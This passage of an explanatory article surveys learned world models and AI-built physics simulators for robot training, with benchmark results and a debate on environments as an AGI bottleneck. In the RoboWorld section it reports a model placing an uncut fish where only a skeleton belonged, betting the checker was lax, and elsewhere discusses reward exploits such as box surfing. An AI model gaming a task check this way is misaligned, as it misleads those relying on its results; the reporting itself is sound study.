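Here S is the network, x₀ is the first set of camera images, m is a memory of a few frames from earlier chunks, and A is the list of actions for the next chunk.

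The network creates frames by *diffusion*, which means removing noise in steps. During training, the developers compress a real chunk into a list of numbers l and mix it with random noise ε:

noisy chunk = (1 − σ) l + σ ε

The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. The network receives the noisy chunk, the memory and the actions, and learns to predict ε − l. If the prediction is exact, subtracting σ times the prediction from the noisy chunk gives l. To generate a new chunk, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in a few steps. This procedure doesn't refer to mass, friction or force. The network only has to produce frames like those that followed similar actions in the recordings.

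Researchers can train or test a policy inside the model. The policy receives the predicted images and chooses actions, and the model uses those actions to predict the next chunk of video. Many policies also need the robot's joint angles, so a second network in GE-Sim 2.0 estimates them. A third network assesses from the frames whether the robot has completed the task, and its output can serve as the reward.

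Errors accumulate because the memory soon consists of the model's own predictions. Suppose each chunk adds 1 millimetre of error to an object's position and multiplies the existing error by L. After n chunks, the error in millimetres is

1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹

Suppose each chunk of generated video adds 1 millimetre of new error and multiplies the error from earlier chunks by L. After 20 chunks, the total error is 20 millimetres if L is 1, but almost 19 centimetres if L is 1.2. If L is 0.8, the error never reaches 5 millimetres. GE-Sim 2.0 damages some of the memory frames during training so that the network learns to work from imperfect ones.

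Physics engines accumulate errors too, but they store an object's shape separately from its position, so a rigid hammer can drift across the bench without changing shape. A video model redraws the hammer in every frame, so the handle may grow longer or the hammer may disappear after passing behind an arm.

### Towels, water and flames without equations

World models are attractive for tool use because nobody has to write equations for each material. To simulate a towel, a physics engine needs a suitable material law and solver. A video model needs recordings of towels instead, and the same network can also learn from recordings of soup or dough.

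*GE-Sim 2.0* reports tests on pouring water, folding towels, passing on a flame and cleaning stains off a mirror. In another test, the robot unplugs a desk lamp, and the model correctly shows the lamp going out. A physics engine would show this only if a developer had programmed the connection between the plug and the light. The recordings also capture details that developers often leave out of simulators, such as the slight flexing of the robot's gears.

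This partly avoids the difficulty Ngo described, because no one has to implement each interaction separately. A model trained on enough videos of people improvising might show a stone driving a peg even though nobody wrote a rule for stones or pegs.

Ordinary video doesn't record weight or force, so a model that receives only a picture has to guess whether a water bottle is frozen and would make a good hammer. Most possible pairs of tool and target also never appear in robot recordings, so the model has to extrapolate from other objects, and its developers can't check the result against a known equation.

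Video models are also slow. GE-Sim 2.0 takes 2.3 seconds to generate 25 frames on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, or about 11 frames a second. The ManiSkill3 simulator produces over 30,000 simpler frames a second on a consumer card. GE-Sim 2.0 can cover up to four times as much simulated time by spacing its frames further apart, but it would still be very slow for the hundreds of millions of episodes that the hide-and-seek agents needed.

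### Playable worlds, robot videos and three-dimensional models

**Playable worlds** respond to a user in real time. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns a text description into a world the user can move through at 24 frames a second. The world stays largely consistent for a few minutes. An agent's actions are mostly limited to moving around. Users can type a request for new weather or a new object, but the object appears without anyone having lifted or made it.

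In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound and more advanced physics. Genie 4 supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, and objects can still change or drift, according to Google DeepMind's overview of the model, also titled *Genie 4*. In an early robotics experiment, a Gemini model planned a task and passed each step to Genie 4 as a text caption. A caption can specify that a robot picks up a screwdriver, but not the joint movements or the strength of the grip. The resulting video therefore can't show whether a particular motor command would work.

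In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Genie researchers say world models are at an early stage, comparable to large language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

**Robot video models** such as GE-Sim 2.0 take the robot's movements as input, so developers can use them to test a policy. *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a more general family of models that handle text, images, video, audio and actions in a single architecture. Developers can train these models further for a particular robot, then use them as environments or to generate training data. GE-Sim 2.0 started from an earlier Cosmos video model, which had learned from a broad range of video how scenes look and move.

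**Models with explicit three-dimensional state** predict the scene itself rather than flat pictures of it. Wang, Chou and colleagues built one, the 3D World Simulator, in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*. Five cameras record the scene as a cloud of coloured points. One network compresses the cloud into a coarse grid of voxels, and a second predicts the next grid from earlier grids and the robot's action. The program expands the predicted grid into small coloured blobs, which it can draw from any viewpoint. The simulator runs at over 50 frames a second on one RTX 5090, partly because it predicts the next state directly instead of using diffusion.

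This model can also predict touch, which camera video doesn't capture, by placing readings from touch sensors in the same three-dimensional space. Videos show real robots folding cloth, inserting a plug and pushing a T-shaped block with policies trained only on data from the model, although videos can't show how often a policy succeeds. The model depends heavily on its training data. In the online demonstration, cloth looks strange if the user moves the arms to places they never reached in the recordings.

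Researchers have also run reinforcement learning inside a world model. Dreamer 4 (Google DeepMind, 2025) learned a model of Minecraft from recorded gameplay and trained an agent inside it. The agent then collected diamonds in the real game without having practised there. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a long task in a learned simulator. But a model trained on Minecraft learns Minecraft's physics, in which a pickaxe's shape has no effect on the stone.

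### Replaying real actions in seven models

A convincing video can still show the wrong result. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared the predictions of seven models with what really happened in 335 episodes recorded for the test, 235 with two kinds of robot and 100 with human hands. The tasks were picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The episodes that people performed or controlled lasted about two minutes each, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them failed.

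Each model received the first real images of an episode and the full list of recorded actions, then predicted the rest of the episode from these alone. An AI system checked the final predicted frame against statements that were true of the real one, such as that the gripper was holding the green cup. Another measure compared where the arms and objects appeared in the predicted and real images throughout the episode. As a check on these measures, 119 people chose the better of two predictions, and their choices matched the scores in about nine out of ten cases.

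The table shows scores out of 100 for the five models tested on AgiBot's G2 robot, with a person controlling it.

| Model | Outcomes, first 30 s | Outcomes, whole episode | Positions, first 30 s | Positions, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
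| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

Every model got worse over time, as expected if errors accumulate. Cosmos 3 Nano ranked second for positions in the first 30 seconds but fourth over whole episodes, so results from a short demonstration may not hold for longer tasks. GE-Sim 2.0 declined much less.

Its outcome score of 60.3 is still not very high. About 40% of the attempts fail, so a model that always showed a success would be right about 60% of the time. The comparison is rough, because an attempt may have several statements to check, but it suggests that a score of 60 may be weak evidence that a model understands cause and effect.

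Models were much better at predicting the arm than the object it handled. Duan and colleagues found this gap in every model they tested, for both robots and human hands. In the first 30 seconds, IRASim scored 78.8 for arm position and 29.1 for object position, while Cosmos 3 Nano scored 89.4 and 45.4. The gap makes sense because the recorded actions almost determine where the arm goes, whereas the object's motion depends on contact. In one example, the predicted arm followed the real one closely, but the model left open a drawer that the real robot had closed.

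Task difficulty also differed from that in a physics engine, which handles rigid objects more easily than liquids. Models generally did well at pouring water, perhaps because a cup is large and easy to locate, and the test checked only the visible result, not the rate of flow. In episodes where a policy controlled the robot, the hardest task for GE-Sim 2.0 was picking up small fruit.

*WorldOracle* comes almost entirely from researchers at AgiBot and NVIDIA, the companies that developed GE-Sim 2.0 and Cosmos 3. GE-Sim 2.0 also had an advantage because its underlying model had already been trained on data from an earlier AgiBot robot. In the first 30 seconds, its combined score was 19.9 points ahead of the next-best model on the AgiBot robot, but only 6.8 points ahead on the YAM robot. The data and code are public, so others can repeat the tests.

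### The bias towards success

In one recording, a gripper closes without catching a piece of fruit, but a model's prediction shows a successful grasp. Training data can cause this error. People usually record demonstrations for robots to copy, so they discard the failures.

Suppose 95% of the recorded attempts to grasp fruit succeed, and the network can't distinguish a firm grasp from a miss by a few millimetres. Its best prediction is then a 95% chance of success, even when the real gripper has missed. If failures made up 40% of the data, the same network would show failures more often, but still at the wrong moments. It also has to learn which small differences in position cause a miss.

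Duan and colleagues therefore included failures in both their training and test recordings. About 20% of the attempts in their own training data failed or went poorly. They didn't train the same model with and without failures, so their results don't show how much of the error comes from one-sided data.

The bias would be especially harmful in reinforcement learning. If a model turns near misses into successes, a policy earns the same reward for a sloppy grasp as for a good one, much as the hide-and-seek agents earned reward by surfing on boxes. But models can also underestimate how often a policy succeeds. Ctrl-World tended to do this in *GE-Sim 2.0*'s tests, and it reproduced only a quarter of a policy's real successes. Distorted images can make a policy fail in the simulator at tasks it can do in reality.

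### Balls that fall too slowly

Video models often depict physics incorrectly, even when no robot is involved. Wang and colleagues tested six video models on five of the GAUGE experiments they had measured in their laboratory. They gave each model the first image and a text description of the objects and the expected motion. They then tracked the object in the generated video and used its known size to convert pixels into metres.

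The rubber ball should have accelerated downwards at 9.81 metres per second squared. The closest result, from a model called Seedance 2.0, was 1.84. At that acceleration, a one-metre fall would take 1.04 seconds instead of 0.45, because an object with acceleration a takes √(2h/a) seconds to fall a height h. In Genie 3, the ball hardly accelerated at all.

The real pendulum took 1.06 seconds to swing back and forth. In the video from Wan 2.7, the closest model, it took 1.83 seconds, about 1.7 times as long. Wan 2.7's falling ball accelerated at only about 0.16 m/s², which would make a fall take nearly eight times as long as it should. Both look like slow motion, but playing the videos faster would not fix them, because the pendulum and the ball would need different speeds.

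Some results were better. Cosmos 3 Nano's wooden cube slid down a slope with an acceleration of 2.06, compared with 2.58 in reality. But for plastic and metal cubes, no model exceeded 0.75, although the real cubes accelerated about as fast as the wooden one. Wan 2.2 passed on 76% of the momentum in Newton's cradle, far more than the physics engines did with their default settings. It did so only when its instructions also listed errors to avoid, and such lists made some other results worse.

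A hammer dropped from a given height hits with energy proportional to its acceleration, so a simulated hammer that accelerates at 1.84 metres per second squared would hit with less than a fifth of the correct energy. A video model may still show the nail sinking to its usual depth, because it doesn't have to calculate the depth from the hammer's speed.

These results concern models that worked from text, so they don't measure how well a model trained on robot actions predicts a particular task. The tests also included Genie 3 but not Genie 4.

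### Useful predictions from imperfect models

A simulator can help developers even if many of its predictions are wrong. *GE-Sim 2.0* reports running one policy on six tasks, both in the model and on a real robot, with 20 real attempts per task. Simulated and real outcomes agreed in 81% of attempts on average, compared with 63% for Ctrl-World. The policy also did worse on broadly the same tasks in the simulator as on the real robot.

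Such a simulator might be able to rank policies too. Suppose it correctly reproduces 80% of successes and 80% of failures. If a policy really succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the simulator will report

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Two policies with real success rates of 40% and 60% would score 44% and 56% in the simulator, a smaller gap but the same ranking. This works only if the simulator is equally accurate for both policies. If the model tends to turn near misses into successes, a policy that often grasps sloppily could score higher than a better one. The tests in *GE-Sim 2.0* used a single family of policies, so they don't show how well the model would compare very different ones.

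The developers also used the model to produce training data. They ran the policy inside it, kept the attempts that the automatic judge scored highly, and added them to the original demonstrations. They then trained the policy further and tested it on the real robot.

| Real task | Original data | With generated data added |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 40% | 55% |
| Folding towels | 40% | 50% |
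| Pulling out a plug | 45% | 65% |

The average rose from 41.7% to 56.7%. If each figure in the average comes from 20 attempts, as in the other tests, the increase is nine more successes out of 60. The judge was right about only 79% of the generated videos, so some of the attempts added to the training data were probably failures, but the data still seem to have helped. The policy also kept learning from real demonstrations, which may have limited the harm from faulty predictions.

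It is less clear whether a robot that uses predictions to choose its actions does better than one that goes straight from observations to actions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, a September 2026 survey of 160 benchmarks by Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, found only 11 that explicitly compared the two approaches. Most benchmarks for world models score only the quality of a prediction. Just four of the 160 turned predictions into actions and measured whether the task succeeded.

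Jena and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks can't show whether world models give robots an advantage. They propose testing policies with and without world models on the same tasks and reporting the difference separately for each ability. For tool use, such a test could show whether predicting the next few seconds helps a robot detect that its screwdriver is about to slip.

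## Building scenes, tasks and rewards in quantity

Before an agent can practise in a simulator, somebody has to fill the simulator with objects, tasks and rewards. Suppose a developer wants a robot to learn to collect empty cans in a bedroom. Each can needs a surface for the camera images, a simpler shape for the contact calculations, a mass and a friction coefficient. If some cans are in a drawer, the drawer needs a joint with a direction, limits and resistance. The developer then has to arrange the room, write an instruction such as "put the cans in the bucket", and write a program that detects when the robot has done it.

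That program should accept any method that works. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of 100 simulated household activities, describes only the goal, in a simple logical language. For the cans, the goal amounts to

inside(c, bucket) for every can c

The simulator uses the objects' positions to check whether the goal has been met, so the robot can carry the cans one at a time or tip them in from a tray. But a check can also accept a wrong result. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a ball in a cup and instead places the cup over the ball.

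Reinforcement learning usually also needs a reward for partial progress, because an untrained robot would almost never collect every can by chance. The robot can exploit a badly written reward. If it earns a point each time a can lands in the bucket, it can earn unlimited points by repeatedly taking one can out and dropping it back in.

### A thousand household activities

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the earlier benchmark to 1,000 activities. To choose them, the team asked 1,461 people what they wanted robots to do, using a list of about 2,000 activities. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. Crowdworkers helped define the activities, and the team assembled 50 scenes and more than 9,000 object models with properties such as mass and friction. Over half of the activities cannot be simulated without liquids, cloth or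 other deformable objects.

The benchmark covers so much partly by replacing difficult physics with rules. An object warms up if it is next to a heat source that is on. Dough in an oven turns into a pie when it reaches a set temperature, and rust comes off only with sandpaper. These rules work like Minecraft's crafting recipes. The robot has to bring the right things together, but it can't ruin the pie by rolling the dough too thin.

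iGibson 2.0, the simulator behind the original 100 activities, used similar shortcuts for cleaning. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, it treats a towel as soaked once it has absorbed a single droplet, and a shelf as clean once at least half of the stain particles are gone. Neither test measures how hard the robot rubs.

Li and colleagues also simplified grasping. Once all of the gripper's fingers touched an object, the simulator fixed the object rigidly to the gripper. With this shortcut, a trained policy succeeded in 46% of attempts at storing decorations in a drawer, 36% at collecting trash and 73% at cleaning a table. Without it, the policy never succeeded at any of the three, which shows that the shortcut had removed much of the difficulty. The researchers hadn't designed a pick-up action that chooses a firm grip, so a better action might recover much of the loss.

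They then tried the trash task with a real robot in a mock apartment. A policy that succeeded about 40% of the time in simulation failed in all 26 real runs. When a person chose each action for the robot, it succeeded in only about 22% of runs. Failed grasps, which could not happen in the simulator, caused around 40% of the failures in both tests.

### 2,500 kitchens from 100 designs

Generative AI began to take over some of this work in *RoboCasa* (2024), which offered 120 simulated kitchens and 100 tasks. Image and 3D generators produced surface textures and some of the objects. In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) expanded the collection to 365 tasks in 2,500 kitchens. They copied 50 floor plans from homes listed on the property website Zillow, designed 50 styles of fittings and textures, and combined every plan with every style.

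New tasks took more work than new kitchens. A language model listed 60 kitchen activities, such as brewing coffee, and drafted task outlines for each, and the researchers then wrote the code for the tasks. People also steered a simulated robot through 55,000 demonstrations, which averaged about 40 seconds each and totaled 612 hours. A program called MimicGen cut some of these into segments, adapted the segments to new object positions and kept the attempts that worked, adding another 1,615 hours of demonstrations.

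The extra hours didn't help. Nasiriany and colleagues first trained a policy on the large collection and then on a few demonstrations of 50 target tasks. With only the human demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 40.0% of attempts on average. With MimicGen's data added, it succeeded in 35.9%, which the researchers attribute to the uneven quality of the generated demonstrations. Variety seems more useful. When the initial training covered 300 tasks instead of 50, the success rate on a set of multi-step tasks not included in that training rose from 23.8% to 32.3%. But the larger set also contained more demonstrations, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

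Simulated kitchens also helped a real robot. Across four tasks with 20 attempts each, its average success rate was 61.8% when trained on real demonstrations alone and 79.8% when simulated ones were added. The tasks involved placing objects and closing a kettle lid, which rigid-body physics handles fairly well. RoboCasa365 does not simulate liquids or cloth. Its water is a region under the tap, and lettuce counts as rinsed once it has been in that region for more than 25 steps, or about a second.

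### Choosing what to simulate by economic value

Gym-Anything for Robotics, released in October 2026, hands nearly all of this work to AI agents, including writing the physics. Aggarwal and Welleck, who are at Carnegie Mellon University, began with a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations through 18,796 tasks. They estimated the value of each occupation from its total wages and divided that value among its tasks. A language model then estimated how much of each task was physical and split the physical part into simple actions, such as threading a bolt. The weight of an action a is

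W(a) = sum over tasks t of W(t) × P(t) × R(a, t)

Here W(t) is the value of the task, P(t) is the share of it that is physical, and R(a, t) is action a's share of the physical part. Suppose a task is worth $10 billion a year, 60% of it is physical, and tightening bolts makes up a quarter of the physical part. The task then adds $1.5 billion to the weight of tightening bolts. The language model supplied both P and R, so the ranking depends on its guesses.

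The system then grouped actions that one simulation could reproduce. The "tighten" group, for example, contains 529 actions, from driving screws to threading spark plugs. For each group, it listed the physics and robot abilities that the actions require. An action counts as covered only if the chosen simulations supply everything on its list, so a simulation with screw threads but no way to limit torque doesn't cover bolt tightening.

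An optimisation program selected 120 groups, each of which would become one simulation. It started with the most valuable work, then added groups for neglected occupations, missing kinds of physics and everyday activities. For everyday activities, it used the hours people spend on each one and kept these separate from the dollar values. Aggarwal and Welleck have built 25 of the 120 simulations so far and call the collection RoboWorld.

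### One agent builds and four audit

To build the wine-pouring simulation, for example, a creation agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 first researches how people do the job and what equipment they use. It receives the instruction to build only after finishing this research, because it might otherwise hurry. It then writes the scene and the physics as code. It may use an existing engine, but it must add any physics the engine lacks and may not replace a missing mechanism with an animation.

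The finished bottle contains 93,750 particles, each representing a 2-millimetre cube of wine, for a total of exactly 750 millilitres. The program models how wine clings to glass and separates from the lip, which determines whether a drip runs down the outside. It also models the trapped air that makes the wine glug, and the bottle empties at a rate that matches measurements of a real one. Two robot arms hold objects by friction alone.

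After the first build, the system sends the agent a fixed message that calls the simulation worse than the best earlier ones. It doesn't say what is wrong, so the agent has to look for weaknesses itself. Four other agents then audit the result, each with a different job:

- One checks whether the scene, its materials and its measurements are realistic.
- One checks whether objects move properly and whether the robot can physically do what the tasks require.
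- One checks speed, settings and documentation.
- One tries to break the simulation using only commands that a robot could legally give.

The auditors read the code, repeat the experiments and report problems for the creation agent to fix. Every simulation goes through three rounds. The wine simulation has 12 physics checks, including ones for how fast the liquid sloshes and how much force tips something over.

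The audits caught errors that a person watching a video might miss. In the welding simulation, the physics engine moved a loose bracket, but the heat calculation kept its copy of the bracket in the old position, and the arc welded that copy. In a cooking simulation, sauce leaked through the steel wall of a tilted pan before reaching the rim.

The adversarial auditor found a real defect in about three quarters of the simulations. When it pushed a football into the turf, for example, the turf launched the ball at high speed. The creation agent repaired these defects and replayed each attack to confirm the repair. These repairs make the worlds safer to train in, but an agent could still find rarer faults during a long training run, as happened with box surfing in hide-and-seek.

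### Writing tasks and testing their rewards

A second creation agent writes the tasks, and it isn't allowed to change the physics to make them easier. One task is to pour 150 millilitres of red wine into a glass, give or take 15 millilitres. The robot must not spill any wine or leave drips running down the bottle, and it must return the bottle to its coaster. A program calculates success from the state of the simulation, without using an AI model as a judge. The reward for an unfinished attempt depends on how much useful progress the robot has made.

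Aggarwal and Welleck compare their success tests with those of older simulations. The table gives some examples.

| Job | Success in an older simulation | Success in RoboWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring | Liquid level within 4 mm of the target, under 100 particles spilled | Correct volume, no spills or drips, bottle returned |
| Tightening a screw | Robot holds the screwdriver and turns a joint by about 90 degrees | Torque driver clicks, and the screw keeps at least 80% of the calculated clamping force |
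| Scanning a barcode | Object close to the scanner and in front of it | Software reads the barcode in the simulated camera image |
| Mixing ingredients | Cooked cookies exist and are on the sheet | Even mixture with at most 2% dry flour and 2% lumps |

Detailed tests create more opportunities for mistakes, so six auditors check each task. In the barcode simulation, they found that an untouched shelf scored higher than a partly scanned one, which would teach a robot to do nothing. Most of the checks only confirmed that nothing had gone wrong. The football program rejected valid goals just inside the post. In a labelling task, the program rejected good work if the object had moved more than 50 millimetres, a limit that was not in the instructions.

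The task agent watches two AI models attempt the tasks, then writes easier or harder versions to get a range of difficulty. This produces 200 environments across the 25 simulations, 175 for training and 25 for testing. Developers can also swap the robot, move the objects or vary the physics.

### What AI models achieved in RoboWorld

Aggarwal and Welleck gave three leading models up to three hours per task. The models received camera images and joint readings, and controlled the robot by sending commands.

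| Model | Test tasks completed | Easier tasks completed | Average reward on easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0/25 | 8/25 (32%) | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0/25 | 6/25 (24%) | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0/25 | 3/25 (12%) | 0.17 |

The models sometimes found clever solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 built its own simulation of a humanoid robot, concluded that the robot couldn't stay standing, and scored a goal by making it kick the ball while falling. Some attempts were less honest. In a fish-filleting task, the same model placed the whole uncut fish in the pan meant for the skeleton, in case the program checked only for the skeleton. The program detected the meat and gave no reward.

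Claude Opus 5.5 earned higher rewards in fewer attempts when it could read privileged state, meaning the exact positions and forces in a simulation. In tests on 11 simulations, it made three attempts at each task and could learn from its earlier failures. Its average reward rose from 0.14 to 0.22 with ordinary observations alone, and from 0.34 to 0.41 when it also had privileged state. Another copy of the model, which had only ordinary observations, earned 0.29 on its first attempt with verbal hints from a coach that could read the simulator's state.

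The models can also write programs that produce training data. Claude wrote control programs for removing the lid of a gift box and for moving a block from the box to a tray. These *code policies* used the exact positions of the objects and succeeded from 96.7% of 2,048 varied starting positions. The researchers used 1,000 of the successful attempts to train π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to do the same tasks from camera images and joint readings. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, which matched Claude's when it controlled the robot directly, and π0.5 took about two minutes per attempt instead of Claude's 29.

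### How strong the evidence for RoboWorld is

π0.5 improved in simulation, but the researchers didn't run the trained policy on a real robot, so the result doesn't show that the simulated gift box is close enough to a real one. The 53% also comes from two tasks in one of the 25 simulations. A cardboard lid is much easier to simulate than wine or molten steel, so success with the lid is weak evidence about the more ambitious physics.

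For each RoboWorld simulation, research agents chose the strongest earlier simulator of the same activity. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged each pair twice without knowing which was which, and preferred RoboWorld's physics in 76% of the comparisons. But Claude Opus 5.5 also built RoboWorld, and hiding the names doesn't remove a model's bias toward its own kind of work. The individual physics checks are stronger evidence, because many compare a simulation with a formula or a published measurement. But these checks also come from the agent that built the simulation, and they can miss errors, since a liquid that sloshes at the right speed can still drip incorrectly.

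The screw-tightening simulation also takes shortcuts. It calculates friction and clamping force, but it moves each screw along a helical joint and starts with the screws already in their holes. A robot can therefore overtighten a screw, but it can't start one crooked and damage the thread.

A robot may also be unable to complete some of the test tasks. The creation agent had to show only that each separate interaction was physically possible, and it could use *phantom forces*, which push an object without any robot touching it. The hardest whiteboard task asks a humanoid to copy a drawing of the Golden Gate Bridge. To show that this was possible, the agent had the robot's hand hold a marker against the board while phantom forces pulled off the cap and drew all 34 strokes. Nobody demonstrated that the robot could stay standing and draw the bridge itself. The models may therefore have failed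 all 25 harder tasks partly because some are impossible with the robot provided. The easier set is better evidence of the models' limits, since at least one model completed 11 of its 25 tasks.

### Running speed and building cost

RoboWorld's detailed physics can be slow, and the auditors accept simulations up to 200 times slower than real time. At that limit, a million ten-second episodes would take one computer 63 years, or 1,000 computers about 23 days. By contrast, the simulated Shadow Hands in Isaac Gym ran at 2,500 times real time, combined across all copies.

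The limit is a maximum, so many of the simulations may be much faster. But low speed could also have affected the test results. Three hours at the slowest permitted speed cover only 54 seconds of simulated time, even if the AI model needs no time to think. In Aggarwal and Welleck's experiments, models learned from a few attempts or from demonstrations. The researchers also offer the environments for reinforcement learning, which usually needs far more attempts. It would probably be practical only in the faster simulations.

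The paper doesn't report how much money or computing time it took to build a simulation. Each one required a long session by the creation agent, three rounds of review by four auditors, and then work on its tasks. This probably costs less than paying specialists to write a wine simulator by hand, but without figures it's hard to say how quickly the other 95 simulations, or thousands more, could be built.

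### Rebuilding real scenes

Developers can also copy a real workplace instead of designing one. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system from SceniX, a robotics firm the company acquired in July. The system records a robot, its cameras, the surrounding objects and demonstrations of the task, rebuilds them as a simulation, then varies the lighting, clutter, physics and camera angle to create thousands of versions. World Labs says that robots have learned complex tasks this way without any real-world training data. Building the simulator still requires real recordings, so developers still have to visit the workplace.

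Photographs record a scene's appearance better than its physics. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used Marble, a World Labs model, to turn panoramic photographs into simulated rooms. The reconstructed worktops were too rough for stable contact, so the program flattened them. It rebuilt rigid objects from images but replaced jointed and deformable ones with similar models from a library. Even so, policies trained on 50 real demonstrations and 50 from varied simulated scenes succeeded in 55% of real attempts in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 37% for policies trained on 100 real demonstrations.

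*Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to do the reconstruction. From photographs or video, the agent writes scripts that model the objects and their joints, chooses a suitable physics solver, and tests whether the simulated objects behave as the task requires. If it has a recording of objects in motion, it also adjusts friction and other properties until the simulation matches. On seven such problems, some of which used the GAUGE recordings, its estimates were off by 4.2% on average, compared with 119% for PhysX's default values.

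The researchers tested the reconstructed worlds on a real robot with dexterous hands. They trained a policy on 60 real demonstrations of each task, then improved it with further practice on the real robot, in a world built by a rival system called SimFoundry, or in their own world. The amount of further practice was the same in all three settings. Each figure comes from 30 real attempts.

| Real task | Demonstrations only | Practice on the real robot | Practice in SimFoundry | Practice in Real2Worlds2Real |
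|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 67% | 87% | 73% | 100% |
| Stacking cups | 53% | 97% | 83% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 43% | 87% | 40% | 93% |
| Taking out a tissue and wiping a table | 47% | 60% | 47% | 70% |
| Screwing on a bottle cap | 53% | 93% | 57% | 93% |
| Average | 53% | 85% | 60% | 91% |

Practice in the new system's worlds was at least as useful as practice on the real robot. The six-point difference between them is ten more successes out of 150, which could be chance, but both produced policies that clearly beat the original. On the gear task, practice in SimFoundry's simulation didn't help because SimFoundry had reconstructed the gears without teeth and with the wrong spacing between their shafts.

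These results are stronger than RoboWorld's because the robot and the objects were real, but they cover a narrower range of physics. None of the five tasks involved liquids, cutting or heavy blows. Every policy also started from real demonstrations. Gu and colleagues found whole scenes harder to rebuild. When they reconstructed real scenes and let gravity act for 1.25 seconds, their system scored 0.63 out of 1 for keeping objects stable, with missing objects counted as failures. The best competing system scored 0.28.

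Once a reconstruction works, the agent can easily vary it. In a simulated cup-stacking task, Gu and colleagues divided a fixed total of 1,000 demonstrations among different numbers of worlds. Success in unfamiliar scenes improved steadily as the number of worlds rose from 10 to 1,000.

They also measured how many *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model processes, it took to build a world. A world for cutting a lemon took 28.1 million tokens when the agent had only its basic instructions, which would cost about $140 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The agent can save successful procedures for later use, and with a library of these it needed 13.9 million tokens. But that library included a procedure for interactive cutting learned on a related task, so a library might not reduce the tokens needed to simulate a job with unfamiliar physics.

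## Whether poor physical simulation slows AI progress

If a simulator can't cut lemons realistically, that is a problem for anyone who wants a lemon-cutting robot. Ngo's suggestion was much broader, because he thought the shortage of such worlds might delay general intelligence. His inference can be written as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training an AI system to general intelligence takes pressure of the kind that tool use may have put on human ancestors.
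2. Simulated worlds can't supply this pressure, because they don't support flexible interaction.
3. Progress towards general intelligence will therefore be slower than it would be with better simulations.

Ngo never stated the argument this strictly. Its conclusion also assumes that developers can't get the same benefit from another source, such as text or real robots.

As of 2026, physical simulation is still poor for some kinds of tool use, but not all. A policy trained in simulation on invented shapes can move real hammers, while physics engines still handle sponges, rebounds and cutting badly. Most of the disagreement has been about whether AI needs simulated worlds at all.

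### Objections to Ngo and his replies

The first commenter on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* thought Ngo had identified the wrong bottleneck. The lack of a program that implemented the rules of Go had never stopped anyone from mastering it. Agents struggled with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, but more Atari games would not have helped them. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had not finished one pass through its training text. The commenter thought few researchers would say their biggest problem was having solved every environment they had.

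Ngo answered that this wasn't very useful evidence. An agent may need better algorithms to win at Go, but winning at Go may not bring anyone closer to AGI. The question is whether different environments would have led to faster progress. He admitted that the case for environments already being a bottleneck in 2020 was much weaker, and said his post was mainly about the coming decades. As a test, he proposed imagining that researchers suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they wouldn't know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, environments will become a bottleneck unless somebody works on them.

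Another commenter, Steve, argued that language data might already be enough. Language was hard to evolve because speaking and understanding are each useless without the other. An AI system trained on human text avoids that problem. Steve thought GPT-3 had learned many human-like concepts this way, and that its architecture was limiting it more than its environment. He thought a better architecture trained on the same text might become an AGI.

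Ngo liked the point about language and edited his post slightly in response. But he doubted that GPT-3 could reason and compared it with Deep Blue, which had also done very well at its task, chess, without becoming generally intelligent. He considered this weaker evidence than the chess case. He thought it plausible, though he was fairly uncertain, that systems trained only on language would stop improving before they could reason. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, broadly agreed but would not rule out that larger models of the same type would learn to reason.

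Shah also wrote that GPT-3 was surprisingly general, and that he now gave more weight to the idea that designing an environment for AGI wouldn't be too hard. Ngo agreed, and said GPT-3 had made him think environments mattered less than he had supposed.

Developers have since kept text prediction as the foundation and added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This supports Steve's view that text can supply many concepts. It also fits Ngo's suspicion that text prediction alone might not be enough. He had suggested marking the good reasoning in GPT-3's training text, which is similar to rewarding a model for correct solutions.

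### Whether Minecraft is already rich enough

In a separate online debate about raising AI agents inside simulations, one participant argued that multiplayer Minecraft may already be complex enough for AGI. The participant added that if AGI needed more realistic physics, simulating that physics would take few resources compared with the AGI itself.

One objection is that a world can be rich enough in principle to produce general intelligence and still be a hopeless place to train an AI. Another participant cited the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. It can support any computation, but nobody knows how to get general intelligence out of it. Evolution and thousands of years of culture shaped the people who wrote human text, so a model trained on that text doesn't have to rediscover everything. An agent that starts from nothing would probably need far more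 computing power.

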